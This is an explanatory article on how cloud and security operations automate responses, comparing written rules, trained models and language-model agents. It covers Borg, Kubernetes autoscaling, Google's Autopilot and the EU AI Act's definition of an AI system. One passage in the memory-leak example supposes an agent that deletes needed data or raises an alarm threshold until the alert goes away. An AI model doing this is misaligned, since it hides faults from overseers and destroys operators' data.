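# Rule-based automation and learned decision-making in cloud and security operations

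## What cloud and security teams automate

Cloud operations teams keep online services running on large pools of shared machines. Security operations teams watch an organisation's systems for attacks and respond to them. Both spend much of their time reacting to events, such as a server that stops answering, a disk that fills up, or a login from a country the account's owner has never visited. They have automated a good part of this work with software that restarts servers, adds capacity, blocks accounts and cuts infected machines off from the network, often with no person involved. Some of this software follows rules that engineers wrote in advance, and some uses models trained on data. Since about 2024, some has used language-model agents, which are language models that work in a loop, reading results and choosing the next step until they stop.

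### The daily work

Google calls the people who run its services site reliability engineers. According to *Introduction*, the opening chapter of Google's 2016 book on the job, a team is responsible for the availability, speed and efficiency of its services, as well as monitoring, emergency response, changes to running software and capacity planning. Google's *Eliminating Toil* describes a typical on-call rotation in which each engineer spends one week as first contact and another as backup, so engineers in a team of six spend at least a third of their time on on-call shifts and interruptions. Google lists rollouts, upgrades, restarts and sorting through alerts as routine chores.

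An *alert* is a notification that monitoring software sends to a person when a measurement crosses a threshold. Google's *Monitoring Distributed Systems* explains that alerts may arrive by pager, by email or in a ticket queue. The channel depends on whether the problem needs a person at once or can wait a few days. Everything else goes into logs that people read only when they have a reason to.

An *incident* is a problem serious enough to need a response. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), written for the US standards agency NIST, gives the stricter definition that security teams use. An event is any observable occurrence involving computing equipment, such as a login attempt. An adverse event is one with a negative consequence. A cybersecurity incident endangers the confidentiality, integrity or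 availability of information or a system without lawful authority, or breaks a security law or policy. An imminent threat of either also counts. Analysts often have to investigate further before they know whether an adverse event is an incident.

The people who do that digging work in a *security operations centre* (SOC), which is a team more than a place. Thousands exist, and no two are organised in quite the same way, according to *11 Strategies of a World-Class Cybersecurity Operations Center* (2022), a guide from MITRE, an American non-profit research company. In *Testing SOAR Tools in Use* (2022), Bridges, Rice and colleagues describe a typical day from their experience with SOCs. Firewalls, intrusion detectors and antivirus programs send their records to a central searchable store, the security information and event management system (SIEM). Junior analysts watch the alerts and work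 through a roughly scripted set of checks on each suspicious one. They may then close it as harmless, pass it to a senior colleague as an incident, or, if it was a false alarm, send it to the specialist who tunes the sensor.

Cloud and security teams both write down their procedures. A *runbook* is a written procedure for a recurring operational task or fault. A *playbook* is its security counterpart, a set order of steps and branches for one type of alert or incident. In practice, people use the terms more loosely. Rees (2020), in *Why I Hate Our Playbooks*, treats them as synonyms and warns that no such document is ever complete. Even so, Google estimates that engineers with a playbook restore service roughly three times as fast as engineers who improvise. This is a rule of thumb based on Google's own experience, not a controlled comparison.

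### Why the work went to software

The number of events grows with the system, and under the older way of working the team has to grow with it. Google wants its on-call engineers to face at most two events in a shift of 8 to 12 hours, because beyond that they cannot investigate properly or learn from what went wrong. When pages come too often, people skim or ignore them, including the real ones. For example, the team that ran Bigtable, one of Google's storage systems, received many pages that were not urgent, and engineers gave them a rote response or none. Google concluded that a page that merits only a robotic response should not go to a person.

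The problem is worse in SOCs. MITRE notes that most organisations produce more data than their SOC can process, and Bridges and colleagues visited one SOC that took in up to 100 gigabytes a day. An analyst has to search several other systems for the context needed to interpret a single log entry. Fatigue from the volume leads to poor investigations and records. In 2012, when NIST issued the previous edition of its guidance, incidents were relatively rare and a team could usually finish with one in a day or two. Nelson and colleagues write that incidents are now frequent and that recovery often takes weeks or months.

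Teams also automate for speed, sometimes because people cannot do a task fast enough. In 2008 Google began moving the database behind its advertising products onto Borg, the system that assigns work to its machines. Borg moves tasks between machines as often as once or twice a week. Each time a master database moved, an engineer had to switch the service over to another copy, which took 30 to 90 minutes, but the team's reliability target allowed less than 30 seconds. According to Google's history of its automation, in 2009 the team finished Decider, a program that completed the switch within 30 seconds 95% of the time. After the move to Borg, the time the team spent on mundane operational tasks fell by 95%. Google's account of Decider does not mention a trained model.

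### The five parts of an automated action

An automated action in either field has five parts. The *signal* is a measurement or message about the state of a system. The *condition* is the test the signal must pass before anything happens. The *choice of action* may be to do nothing or to call a person. The *actuator* is the interface through which the decision takes effect, such as a command that restarts a server or disables an account. The *check afterwards* shows whether the action worked.

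*The Vision of Autonomic Computing* (Kephart and Chess, 2003) describes an earlier, similar scheme, in which a manager program monitors a component, analyses the results, plans a response and executes it, drawing on a shared store of knowledge. That loop has no separate check at the end because the next round of monitoring does that job. Treating the check as a separate step is useful because real systems differ a good deal in whether they have one.

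Automatically fixing a full disk involves all five parts. A server that runs out of disk space can stop working, and the cause is usually something like old logs or temporary files. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, handles many such cases automatically for customers of its managed service, and its *AMS automatic remediation of alerts* gives the rules.

The signal is the amount of space in use on one part of a disk. The condition is that usage has exceeded a set value six times in the last 30 minutes, so one brief spike is not enough. Even then, the software does not enlarge volumes that are already bigger than 2 tebibytes (about 2.2 terabytes) or that belong to an array of several disks. It also waits at least six hours after enlarging a volume before enlarging it again.

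The software always deletes temporary files first, and enlarges the volume only if that frees too little space. If the rules forbid enlargement, AWS asks the customer what to do. The software uses ordinary tools: a disk cleaner on Windows, log rotation and removal on Linux, and a command that enlarges the volume.

After the clean-up, the software checks whether enough room was freed and enlarges the disk only if it wasn't. An enlargement needs no separate check, because the original alarm will go off again if the disk keeps filling. AWS caps enlargements at three a week and five over the system's lifetime, so a faulty program that writes endless logs can't trigger them indefinitely, and a person eventually has to look.

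A rule's signal, condition or actuator can fail while the others work. Google once set up a storage cluster so that the first disk in each 12-disk machine stayed unused. A year later, another piece of automation took an unused first disk to mean that a machine held no data, and wiped the whole cluster. The data survived in copies elsewhere. The signal was accurate and the actuator worked as intended, but the condition was wrong because a machine with an unused first disk could still hold data on its other disks.

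The parts are also separable, so a person, a script or an AI system can trigger the same action. AWS offers the disk enlargement as a ready-made runbook, which increases the size of a volume and extends the file system to fill it. The runbook uses the permissions of a role that the customer assigns, or otherwise those of the user who starts it. An engineer can start it from a console, and a script can start it when usage passes 90%. A trained model that forecasts disk usage could start it hours before the disk would fill. A language-model agent could start it after reading the logs and judging the growth to be legitimate. The actuator and the resulting disk are the same in all four cases. Only the condition and the choice of action differ, and inspecting the disk doesn't reveal them.

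In rule-based automation, every possible path is written in advance, and an engineer can read it in the procedure. For example, one AWS runbook for disk problems first confirms that the server is managed, then checks its operating system. If the server uses Windows, the runbook runs the Windows diagnosis and chooses its next step based on whether any volume can be extended.

### From scheduled scripts to agents

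The oldest form of this automation is the scheduled script. Unix systems have had cron, a program that runs commands at set times, since the 1970s, and administrators use it for backups, clean-ups and similar tasks. Google's automation began with simple Python scripts that restarted crashed services, tracked which service belonged on which machine and searched logs for certain patterns. In the 2000s, vendors such as Opalis and RealOps made runbook automation a product category. An operator laid out a procedure as a flow chart, and the software carried it out across other vendors' tools. Cloud providers now supply procedures too, including more than 300 predefined runbooks from AWS.

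In March 2001 IBM's research chief, Paul Horn, proposed "autonomic computing", named after the part of the nervous system that regulates the heartbeat without conscious attention. Administrators would set goals, and systems would configure, optimise, repair and protect themselves. In October IBM warned in a manifesto that software was becoming too complex for people to manage. Kephart and Chess expected autonomic computing to come in stages, with software first gathering information, then advising, and finally acting on lower-level decisions by itself. They did not specify how the software would make decisions. Their article allows for both rules written by people and statistical diagnosis, so a system could be fully autonomic without any learned components.

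Google reached much of that goal with conventional engineering. Borg is a *cluster scheduler*, software that decides which machine runs each piece of work in a data centre. *Large-scale cluster management at Google with Borg* (Verma, Pedrosa and colleagues, 2015) described it after more than a decade in production. Borg ranks candidate machines by built-in criteria, restarts tasks that fail a health check, and helps one engineer look after a few tens of thousands of machines. A related tool, the *autoscaler*, changes how many copies of a service run, or how much processor and memory each copy gets. In 2016, Google advised against "magic" monitoring systems that try to learn thresholds or detect causes automatically. That advice is now a decade old, and the rewritten edition of Google's *Site Reliability Engineering* covers the impact of AI.

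Two terms from Gartner, a market research firm, mark the next stage. In 2016 it introduced AIOps, for the use of machine learning on the data that IT operations produce. In 2017 it coined SOAR, short for *security orchestration, automation and response*, for software that connects a SOC's tools and runs playbooks across them. Of the two terms, only AIOps refers to learning. According to Bridges and colleagues, a SOAR tool differs from a SIEM in having configurable playbooks, which guide analysts and automate many of their steps.

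AIOps did use trained models, but they seldom took action. Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2025) report that a model tuned to one software system often did much worse after even minor changes to that system. Most work on automatic repair had only sorted incidents or recommended a fix. Of the five parts, the condition was where most of the learning occurred, and a person or a written rule handled the steps after it.

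Language models expanded what teams can automate at the later steps. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 183 papers from 2020 to 2024 on language models in IT operations and found that interest surged after the release of ChatGPT. A language model can read raw logs that earlier methods needed engineers to process first. It can also write scripts and call outside tools, so a single model can interpret the signal, choose the action and carry it out.

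### Automated actions and AI decisions

Automation does not need AI to act without a person. Google wrote in 2016 that thousands of its machines went into repair every day with no effort from its engineers, and it credited software design for this, not machine learning. A count of automated actions therefore doesn't measure how many decisions AI made. A company that reports a million automatic repairs a month may have used a trained model in all of them or in none. The question is how much of the automation now used in cloud and security operations is learned, and what written rules and learned models can each be trusted to do.

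What teams automate with AI affects estimates of *embedded leverage*, which is an AI system's ability to affect outcomes because people have already built it into working systems. An AI system that already chooses which accounts to disable has more embedded leverage than one that only drafts summaries for an analyst.

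## How to tell a rule from a learned decision

The result of an automated action doesn't show whether a rule or a learned decision produced it. Telling them apart requires examining the system's *mapping* from inputs, such as a memory reading or a security alert, to outputs, such as a restart. Most systems in cloud and security operations can be sorted by who or what produced the mapping, whether it changes while the system is in use, and how wide a range of actions it can lead to.

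The answers to the three questions are independent. For example, a system can have a learned mapping that never changes and only two possible actions. Words like "intelligent" and "autonomous" don't specify which of the three questions they refer to, so a vendor can truthfully apply them to very different products.

### Who or what produced the mapping

A decision is *rule-based* if someone wrote out the whole mapping from inputs to outputs in advance and no trained model is involved when it runs. It is *learned* if training derived the mapping from data. *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?* (Poretschkin and Naeven, 2026) grades the cases in between by how far data shaped the mapping.

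At Level 0, people specify everything, such as "restart the service at 90% memory". At Level 1, people choose the form of the mapping and software fills in the numbers from data. For example, an engineer might assume that a service's memory use equals *a* + *b* × requests per second, and let software estimate *a* and *b* from last month's records. At Level 2, software also uses the data to choose among options that people listed, such as which five of 40 measurements to include in the formula.

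At Level 3, the structure itself comes from the data. A decision tree is a set of nested if-then tests, and the learning algorithm chooses the tests, their cut-offs and their order. At Level 4, the system also learns how to represent its input. Neural networks, including language models, belong here because they learn which features of a log file matter without people specifying them.

The definition of a learned decision includes everything from Level 1 up, because even estimating two numbers from records is a form of training. This definition is broad, and many engineers would hesitate to call a fitted straight line AI.

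### Responsive, learned and adaptive

A system is *responsive* if its output changes with its input while its rule stays the same. An autoscaler on a fixed formula is responsive and nothing more. A common formula is:

new copies = current copies × measured usage ÷ target usage, rounded up

With four copies running at 90% usage and a target of 60%, the formula gives six copies. At 45% usage it gives three. The formula is the same after a year as on the first day, although the number of copies may change many times a day and the service may seem to be learning traffic patterns.

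A system is *adaptive* if its mapping from inputs to outputs changes with data while the system is in use. One test is to give it the same input at different times. If the outputs differ and chance doesn't explain the difference, the mapping has probably changed.

Stored information complicates this test. Because of the six-hour wait in AWS's disk automation, the same reading can trigger an enlargement at noon and nothing at two o'clock. The software hasn't learned anything in between, because the time since the last enlargement is just another input. An alarm whose threshold is the average of the last 30 days plus a margin doesn't learn either. The threshold changes, but people fixed both the formula and which records it uses. Poretschkin and Naeven put fixed statistics such as means and counts at Level 0. Google's Autopilot, which sets memory limits from a job's past usage, is a borderline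 case.

Learned systems need not be adaptive. A language-model agent usually runs with frozen weights, meaning that the numbers produced by training don't change as the agent handles incidents. It can still deal with an error message nobody anticipated, because it maps any text to an output. It would have handled that message the same way on its first day, so it has not adapted in the strict sense, though people often call this adapting. By contrast, a spam filter that retrains itself every night is strictly adaptive, but it can only pass a message or block it.

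*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026), which interprets the EU's law on artificial intelligence, defines adaptiveness more broadly. It includes behaviour that changes with feedback, the memories an agent accumulates, and *in-context learning*, where a model picks up a pattern from the text in front of it without any change to its weights. This broader definition has some merit, because an agent that keeps notes on past incidents may treat Friday's alert differently from an identical one on Monday, and a test run on Monday won't reveal that. The notes could be considered mere input, like the disk automation's six-hour timer, but engineers decided exactly what the timer does, whereas the agent decides what to write down and how to use it later. The strict definition, which requires the weights to change, keeps the categories distinct, but it is still useful to know whether an agent has a memory.

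### How wide the choice is

*Discretion* is the range of actions a decision-maker can choose from in a given situation. A restart script can restart the server or leave it alone. An autoscaler that can run between 2 and 20 copies has 19 possible outputs, each a number of copies. An agent with a command line can write any command and combine commands in any order, so nobody can list all its possible actions in advance.

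An agent's permissions limit which actions it can choose. With read-only access, the same agent can choose what to look at and what to report, but it can't restart anything. Its discretion therefore depends on how a team deploys the model as well as on the model itself.

### Five kinds of automated decision

Together, the questions about origin and discretion divide systems into five kinds, which differ in what sets the condition for acting and what sets the action.

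| Kind | What sets the condition | What sets the action |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed script | A written test | Written steps, with any branches laid out in advance |
| Feedback rule | A written formula, applied again to each new measurement | The amount the formula gives |
| Trained model that feeds a fixed rule | A model's score or forecast, compared with a written threshold | Written steps |
| Trained model that picks from a fixed list | A written test or a model | The model's choice among actions that people listed |
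| Language-model agent that composes its own actions | An alert, a request or the agent's own reading of the logs | Commands the agent writes as it goes |

The first two are rule-based. The other three each contain a learned decision, and any of them can either stay fixed after training or keep learning while in use.

Suppose a web service runs as four copies, each with a limit of 2 gigabytes of memory. If a copy exceeds its limit, the operating system kills it and customers see errors. Average usage has just reached 90%. Traffic may have risen, someone may have changed a setting, or the latest release may have a *memory leak*, a fault that makes a program hold on to memory it no longer needs.

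A fixed script restarts any copy that stays above 90% for five minutes. If there is a leak, the restart helps for a few hours, until the memory fills up again. If the cause is heavy traffic, the restart makes things worse for a while because the other three copies have to handle the missing copy's load.

A feedback rule with the formula above raises the number of copies from four to six. This helps when traffic is heavy, because spreading the same load over six copies lowers usage to about 60%. But when the cause is a leak, the new copies leak too, so the rule keeps adding more until it reaches its maximum, and the company pays for machines that don't solve the problem.

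In the third kind, a model trained on several months of records forecasts memory use an hour ahead, and a written rule adds two copies whenever the forecast exceeds 80%. If traffic peaks every Monday morning, the extra copies are ready before the customers arrive. The model affects only when the rule adds copies. A bad forecast can leave the service with two copies it doesn't need or two fewer than it needs. If a leak is driving up memory use, the rule still adds two copies, because that is the only action it specifies.

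In the fourth kind, the model chooses among five actions: restart, add copies, raise the memory limit, go back to the previous release or page an engineer. It has trained on past incidents and the fixes that ended them, so it can recognize when memory use has climbed steadily since a release, regardless of traffic, and go back to the previous release. A wrong choice can do more harm than running two spare copies. For example, the previous release may lack a security fix. But engineers can work out the worst result of each action in advance and remove any action from the list.

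A language-model agent might compare times in the logs and find that usage began to rise when someone changed a setting, which stopped a cache from deleting old entries. It could then correct the setting, restart the copies one at a time and see usage fall. Nobody had listed that repair in advance, or the bad options also open to the agent, such as deleting data the service needs or raising the alarm threshold until the alert goes away.

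Most products combine several kinds. Poretschkin and Naeven grade a combined system by its most data-driven component, and they insist on looking at the whole workflow because judging by a single component can give the wrong answer. Their rule makes sense for deciding whether a law should apply, but it would badly inflate a count of learned decisions. A 20-step playbook with one trained phishing detector would count as entirely learned, although people wrote the other 19 steps. When counting learned decisions, it is better to classify each decision separately.

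### Who wrote the rule

The five kinds describe how a system makes decisions while running, regardless of where its rule came from. The rule's origin is often unclear from the rule itself.

Poretschkin and Naeven show this with two credit scorecards built from public records of 150,000 borrowers. A scorecard gives an applicant points based on facts such as income band and past late payments. For the first card, a decision-tree algorithm chose the bands and an automatic procedure chose which facts to use. For the second, people chose both, setting the bands after studying default rates. Logistic regression, a standard formula that turns a weighted sum into a probability, then set the points for both cards.

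The two cards were nearly alike in places. For payments that had been 30 to 59 days late, the automatic card gave 8 points for none, −13 for one and −28 for two or more, while the manual card gave 8, −14 and −29. They also predicted defaults about equally well, scoring 0.852 and 0.850 on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But the automatic card is at Level 3 and the manual card is at Level 1. Later editing can also change the classification. The structure still comes from the data if an expert merges two similar bands, but not if the expert discards the algorithm's bands and draws new ones.

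The origin of a security rule can also be unclear. A rule that locks an account after seven failed logins may come from an engineer's habit, a lesson from an old incident or an algorithm's search through a year of login records. The rule runs the same way in each case, so only its development history shows where it came from.

Language models can also write rules. If a model writes a restart script and an engineer installs it, the script's decisions are rule-based because no trained model is involved when it runs. By contrast, a decision tree printed as if-then tests is still learned, because the tests are the trained model in readable form. For any written rule, it therefore makes sense to record separately whether a person or a model wrote it.

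### Where EU law draws the line

The AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence, requires a yes-or-no answer because most of its duties apply only to an "AI system". An annex to the first draft listed techniques, including general statistical procedures and optimisation. According to Poretschkin and Naeven, critics objected that the list would cover a lot of conventional software, and the definition in the final text names no techniques.

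Article 3(1) instead describes a machine-based system that works with some autonomy and may adapt after deployment. The system infers from its input how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions that can affect its surroundings. Recital 12, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, excludes systems based on "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations". The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 but did not change this definition, which is still in force.

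The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) explains the Act's definition in detail. The Commission first published the guidelines in February 2025 and formally issued them that July as C(2025) 5053. They aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

The Commission treats autonomy and adaptiveness separately. Autonomy requires only some independence from human involvement. A system that needs a person to type in its inputs still qualifies if it then produces an output that nobody controlled by hand or specified exactly. The law firm Linklaters, in *EU – Guidance on "AI systems"*, notes that most computer programs, including Microsoft Word, run by themselves once written. A nightly clean-up script would also qualify, so autonomy so defined does little to distinguish AI from other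 automation.

The Commission describes adaptiveness as self-learning that changes a system's behaviour in use, so that the same input may give a different result. Adaptiveness is optional because Article 3(1) uses the word "may", so frozen weights don't stop an agent from being an AI system. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) traces autonomy and adaptiveness through earlier definitions. The OECD already described autonomy as a matter of degree in 2019, while adaptiveness added the idea of change over time.

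That leaves inference as the deciding element. According to the Commission, a system in use infers when it produces outputs from inputs. During development, inference means deriving a model or algorithm with AI techniques, either machine learning or "logic- and knowledge-based approaches" that reason from facts and rules encoded by experts. This is close to the question of who or what produced the mapping. The legal test does not consider discretion, so a spam filter with two possible outputs and an agent with a command line both count as AI systems, though the agent can do far more.

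### The exclusions, applied to an autoscaler and a playbook

Section 5.2 of the guidelines describes four groups of systems that fall or may fall outside the definition because they have limited capacity to analyse patterns and adjust their output. *Basic data processing* follows explicit human instructions with no learning, reasoning or modelling at any stage, such as a database listing last month's customers. *Classical heuristics* are rules of thumb for finding a good enough answer. The Commission's example is a chess program that scores positions by a built-in formula. *Simple prediction* covers systems that a basic statistical rule could match, such as forecasting tomorrow's temperature from last week's average. *Mathematical optimisation* covers systems that speed up or approximate established methods, sometimes with machine learning.

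An autoscaler that follows a fixed formula falls outside the definition because it counts as basic data processing. One that predicts next Monday's traffic by averaging recent Mondays also falls outside, because it counts as a simple prediction system.

An autoscaler with a trained traffic forecast is harder to classify. The nearest example in the guidelines is a satellite network in which machine-learning models predict traffic and help allocate power and bandwidth. A learned autoscaler does the same with servers. The Commission puts the satellite system outside the definition, reasoning that it performs about as well as established methods and that its adjustments make the system more efficient without altering how it makes decisions. But the Commission also describes an AI system that uses machine learning to estimate energy consumption from smart meters, weather and consumer behaviour.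 Forecasting server load from past traffic, the calendar and customer behaviour is much the same task. The satellite example is the closer match because it also allocates resources, but part of the argument for exclusion would not apply to a forecaster that clearly outperformed established methods.

The Commission's guidelines don't make clear whether a security playbook with branches written by analysts counts as AI. The playbook's rules seem to be "defined solely by natural persons", but the Commission counts expert systems as AI, including early programs that encoded doctors' knowledge and drew conclusions from a patient's symptoms. A playbook similarly encodes analysts' knowledge and draws conclusions from an alert. Later in the guidelines, the Commission mentions "certain non-AI medical device expert systems" without explaining how these differ from the expert systems it counts as AI.

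The best way to separate the two is probably to ask whether the software combines rules into a chain of reasoning that nobody wrote down. A classic expert system does this, because people write hundreds of separate rules and a reasoning program works out which ones apply and in what order. An ordinary playbook should fall outside the definition, because someone mapped every path beforehand. A tool that chains hundreds of detection rules to reach a verdict could fall inside it, even without a trained model. If a trained phishing detector were added to the playbook, that component would very likely fall inside the definition too, since the Commission gives a spam filter trained on labelled emails as an example of supervised learning.

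### The objections

The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a human rights group, argued within a day of the first publication that the exclusions contradict the Act. According to recital 12, the capacity to infer goes beyond basic data processing. In the guidelines, however, the Commission describes optimisation methods such as linear and logistic regression as having the capacity to infer but not going beyond basic data processing. ICCL's *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025) also objects to the claims that long-established use may indicate that a system does only basic data processing and that a system may fall outside the definition because of its performance. Neither length of use nor performance has much to do with how a system works. Both claims are still in the July version.

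Poretschkin and Naeven independently found the same contradiction. They add that fitting a regression is itself an optimisation, so it is unclear what it would mean for a regression to "improve" or "accelerate" an optimisation. They see two possible readings. If the Commission meant to exclude regression, systems at Level 1 may fall outside the definition, those at Level 3 and above fall inside, and Level 2 is uncertain. If fitting numbers to data already counts as deriving a model, the threshold drops to Level 1. ICCL reaches a similar result with a different argument, that regression is exempt only when it helps a system run faster and is covered when it is used to decide something about a person. An autoscaler that predicts memory use with a fitted line could fall inside or outside the definition.

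Lawyers have focused on the treatment of human-written rules. The legal blog Data Protection Report notes that recital 12 appears to exclude rules defined only by people but include expert systems, whose rules people also define. The guidelines make this problem worse, according to the blog, and the Commission probably means to exclude basic rules and include complex ones, without any clear line between them. *What's Really Different with AI?* (2025), on the safety of automated driving, argues that any sufficiently complex rule-based system could be said to infer. On that view, a playbook becomes AI once it is big enough. The chain-of-reasoning test avoids this result, because adding branches to a chart doesn't change the kind of system it is, but the test isn't in the guidelines.

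The Commission's answer is that nobody should apply the definition mechanically. It says each system needs an assessment based on its own architecture and functions, and that no complete list of the systems covered or excluded is possible. This is reasonable, since two products sold as autoscalers can work in entirely different ways. But someone assessing a single system still needs to know what counts as inference, and the guidelines and the recital contradict each other on regression.

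The Court of Justice may clarify the distinction in a pending case. EU Law Radar's *Case C-245/25, DZI* reports that a Bulgarian court has asked, among other things, whether the Act's high-risk category can include software that "generates automated outcomes or uses elements of artificial intelligence". The question covers both ordinary automation and AI, but the Court could answer it without defining either, because the dispute is over software that helped an expert witness prepare a report.

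Whether a tool counts as an AI system under the Act may matter little to cloud and security teams, because the Commission expects the vast majority of AI systems to face no requirements under it. Linklaters considers the question largely academic outside the regulated uses. The 2026 amendments in the Digital Omnibus also narrowed the "safety component" route into the high-risk category. AI used solely for non-safety aspects of performance optimisation, service efficiency or automation doesn't count as a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety. Most autoscalers would qualify for that exemption even if they were AI systems, though one that kept a hospital's emergency service running might not.

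## Cluster schedulers and autoscalers

Neither cluster schedulers nor autoscalers need a trained model, though engineers have tried learned methods for both. *Horizontal* autoscaling changes the number of copies of a program, while *vertical* autoscaling changes each copy's processor and memory limits. Google has published side-by-side results for a written rule and a learned method that set memory limits on its production systems, so readers can estimate how much the learning added.

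### How a scheduler places work

Borg, Google's scheduler, keeps new tasks in a queue and works through it from high to low priority. Within a priority level it takes users in turn, so one person's large job doesn't hold up everyone behind it. Verma and colleagues describe two steps for placing each task. *Feasibility checking* finds the machines that meet the task's requirements, such as a type of processor, and have enough available resources. Borg counts resources used by lower-priority tasks as available because it can evict those tasks. *Scoring* then ranks the machines that remain.

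A machine scores higher if using it would require evicting few tasks, or if it already holds the program's files. Installing files takes up about 80% of a task's startup time, which is typically about 25 seconds. Scores are also higher for placements that spread tasks across separate power supplies, so that one failure doesn't stop them all, and that mix high- and low-priority tasks on each machine, so that the high-priority ones can displace the others when their load jumps.

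Borg at first spread work evenly across machines, which left each one some headroom but often left none with room for a large task. Filling machines as tightly as possible fixes that, but it hurts anyone who has underestimated what their program needs. Tight packing can also strand resources. Suppose a task needs 2 processor cores and 8 gigabytes of memory, and one machine has 10 cores and 8 gigabytes free while another has 4 cores and 16 gigabytes. On the first machine, the task would use up the memory and leave 8 cores that nothing can use. On the second, it would leave room for another task of the same size. Borg's engineers chose a hybrid score designed to avoid stranding, and it packed Google's work 3–5% more efficiently than the tightest-fit method. Google later added a heuristic for stranded resources that AlphaEvolve, its AI system for writing programs, found.

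If the chosen machine is too full, Borg evicts lower-priority tasks, starting with the lowest, until the new task fits. The evicted tasks are killed and go back into the queue. Each could then evict a slightly less important task, and so on, so Borg doesn't let production tasks evict each other.

Kubernetes, an open-source system for running services on clusters, works in much the same way. It calls a copy of a program a pod and a machine a node. The scheduler filters out nodes that can't take the pod, scores the rest and picks the highest-scoring one, breaking ties at random. Unlike Borg, it considers evicting other pods only when filtering leaves no node, according to Kubernetes' *Scheduling Framework*. Kubernetes' *Pod Priority and Preemption* warns that a malicious user could create pods at the highest priority and evict other users' pods, so administrators may need to restrict who can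 use the high priorities.

These schedulers have wide discretion even though they use no learning. A typical Google cluster has about 10,000 machines, so a scheduler can have thousands of options for placing a single task, which it ranks by criteria that engineers wrote. The approach has also coped with growth. *Borg* (Tirmazi, Barker and colleagues, 2020) compared Google's records from 2011 and 2019 and found that clusters of similar size had seven times as many tasks to schedule, while the time needed to place them had hardly changed.

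However, a scheduler can only place jobs well if their resource requests are accurate. In the 2019 records, which cover eight clusters, the memory and processor time that jobs had reserved consistently added up to well over 100% of what the clusters had. Borg allowed this on the assumption that jobs would use less than they had reserved. When the jobs on a machine need more than it has, Borg has to kill at least one of them. A vertical autoscaler is meant to set the reservations accurately.

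### The Kubernetes formula

Horizontal scaling is simpler. Kubernetes' *Horizontal Pod Autoscaling* gives the same formula as the feedback rule in the web-service example, which multiplies the current number of copies by the ratio of load to target and rounds up. Kubernetes repeats the calculation every 15 seconds by default. Once the rule has raised four copies to six, they stay at about the 60% target if traffic holds steady. If load then rises to 65%, the ratio is 1.08, and Kubernetes adds no copies because it ignores differences of up to 10%. At 70%, it adds a seventh copy.

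Kubernetes applies several written rules alongside the formula. It adds copies at once, but when removing them it uses the highest number that the formula has given in the past five minutes. Without that delay, a brief dip in traffic would remove copies that the service needed again a moment later. If engineers specify several metrics, Kubernetes applies the formula to each one and uses the largest result.

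Kubernetes scales even more cautiously when measurements are missing. Suppose three of the four copies report 90% load and the fourth reports nothing. Because the formula would add copies, Kubernetes counts the missing measurement as 0%. This lowers the average to 67.5%, so the result is five copies instead of six. If the formula would remove copies, Kubernetes counts the missing measurement as exactly on target.

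The formula assumes that adding copies reduces the load on each one proportionally. This is roughly true of web traffic that a load balancer spreads evenly. It is false for a memory leak. It is also false when every copy is waiting for the same slow database, where adding copies can lengthen the queue. The formula cannot distinguish these cases because the load figure may be the same in all of them.

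It also acts late. *Stability-Aware Proactive Autoscaling Using a Double Deep Q-Network in Cloud Computing Environments*, a 2026 paper, lists the trend, response time, waiting time and future need as factors that a threshold on processor load leaves out. Kubernetes can use response time if engineers supply it as a metric, but its formula contains no forecast. If a new copy takes five minutes to start, the service runs short for those five minutes, even if the same shortage happens every Monday at nine. An engineer can get around this by supplying a forecast as the metric. If the forecast comes from a trained model, the system combines a learned condition with a written action.

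### Autopilot's moving window

Google's Autopilot scales jobs horizontally and vertically, but its published results are mostly about memory limits. Rzadca, Findeisen and colleagues (2020), in *Autopilot*, explain why people set these limits badly. Borg kills a task as soon as it exceeds a *hard* memory limit, while a task with a *soft* limit may exceed it until its machine runs short of memory. Either way, a job's owner has good reason to ask for too much, and Google calls the unused part *slack*. Autopilot set limits with one of two main methods, called recommenders.

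The *moving-window recommender* is a written rule. For memory, the monitoring system records each task's peak use in every five-minute period. The recommender gives older records less weight:

weight = 2^(−age ÷ half-life)

A measurement's weight halves every 48 hours for memory and every 12 hours for processor use.

The recommender then takes the 98th percentile of the weighted records for a job that can tolerate few memory kills, and the recent maximum for a job that can tolerate almost none. Percentiles are calculated over units of load rather than units of time. For example, if a job uses 1 unit for nine periods and 10 units for one, a limit of 1 is enough 90% of the time, but nearly half of the total load is above it. The load-based 90th percentile is 10, which covers all of the load.

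Finally, the recommender adds a margin of 10–15%, or less for large limits, and uses the highest recommendation of the past hour. A job whose percentile was 10 gigabytes would get a limit of 11 to 11.5 gigabytes. This half of Autopilot is responsive but not adaptive, because people chose the half-lives, percentiles and margins, and the same settings apply to every job of a given type.

### Autopilot's learned method

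The *machine-learning recommender* chooses some of those settings separately for each job. It contains a large number of small models, which differ in how quickly they discount old data and how much safety margin they add. Each model tries every possible limit *L* and picks the one with the lowest cost:

cost(*L*) = *a* × overruns(*L*) + *b* × underruns(*L*) + *c* × change(*L*)

Overruns are measurements above the limit, which can lead to killed tasks and delays for users, and underruns are measurements below it, which mean wasted machine capacity. The change term is 1 if *L* differs from the model's previous choice and 0 otherwise. It is included because a task with a new limit may no longer fit on its machine. If *d* is the model's discount rate, the new overrun count is (1 − *d*) times the old count plus *d* times the number of measurements above *L* in the latest period. The underrun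 count is calculated the same way from measurements below *L*.

An invented example shows what the weights do. A job has a limit of 6 gigabytes and 100 recent measurements: 50 between 2 and 3 gigabytes, 40 between 3 and 4, eight between 4 and 5, and two between 5 and 6. Measurements in the band just under a limit count as neither overruns nor underruns. In this example, *b* is 1, *c* is 10, and older data is ignored.

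| Limit | Overruns | Underruns | Cost if *a* = 3 | Cost if *a* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 GB | 50 | 0 | 160 | 510 |
| 4 GB | 10 | 50 | 90 | 160 |
| 5 GB | 2 | 90 | 106 | 120 |
| 6 GB (current) | 0 | 98 | 98 | 98 |

If an overrun carries three times the penalty of an underrun, the model cuts the limit to 4 gigabytes. If it carries ten times the penalty, the limit stays at 6. In the first case, raising the change penalty from 10 to 20 would also keep the limit at 6, since the total penalty for the 4-gigabyte limit would then be 100.

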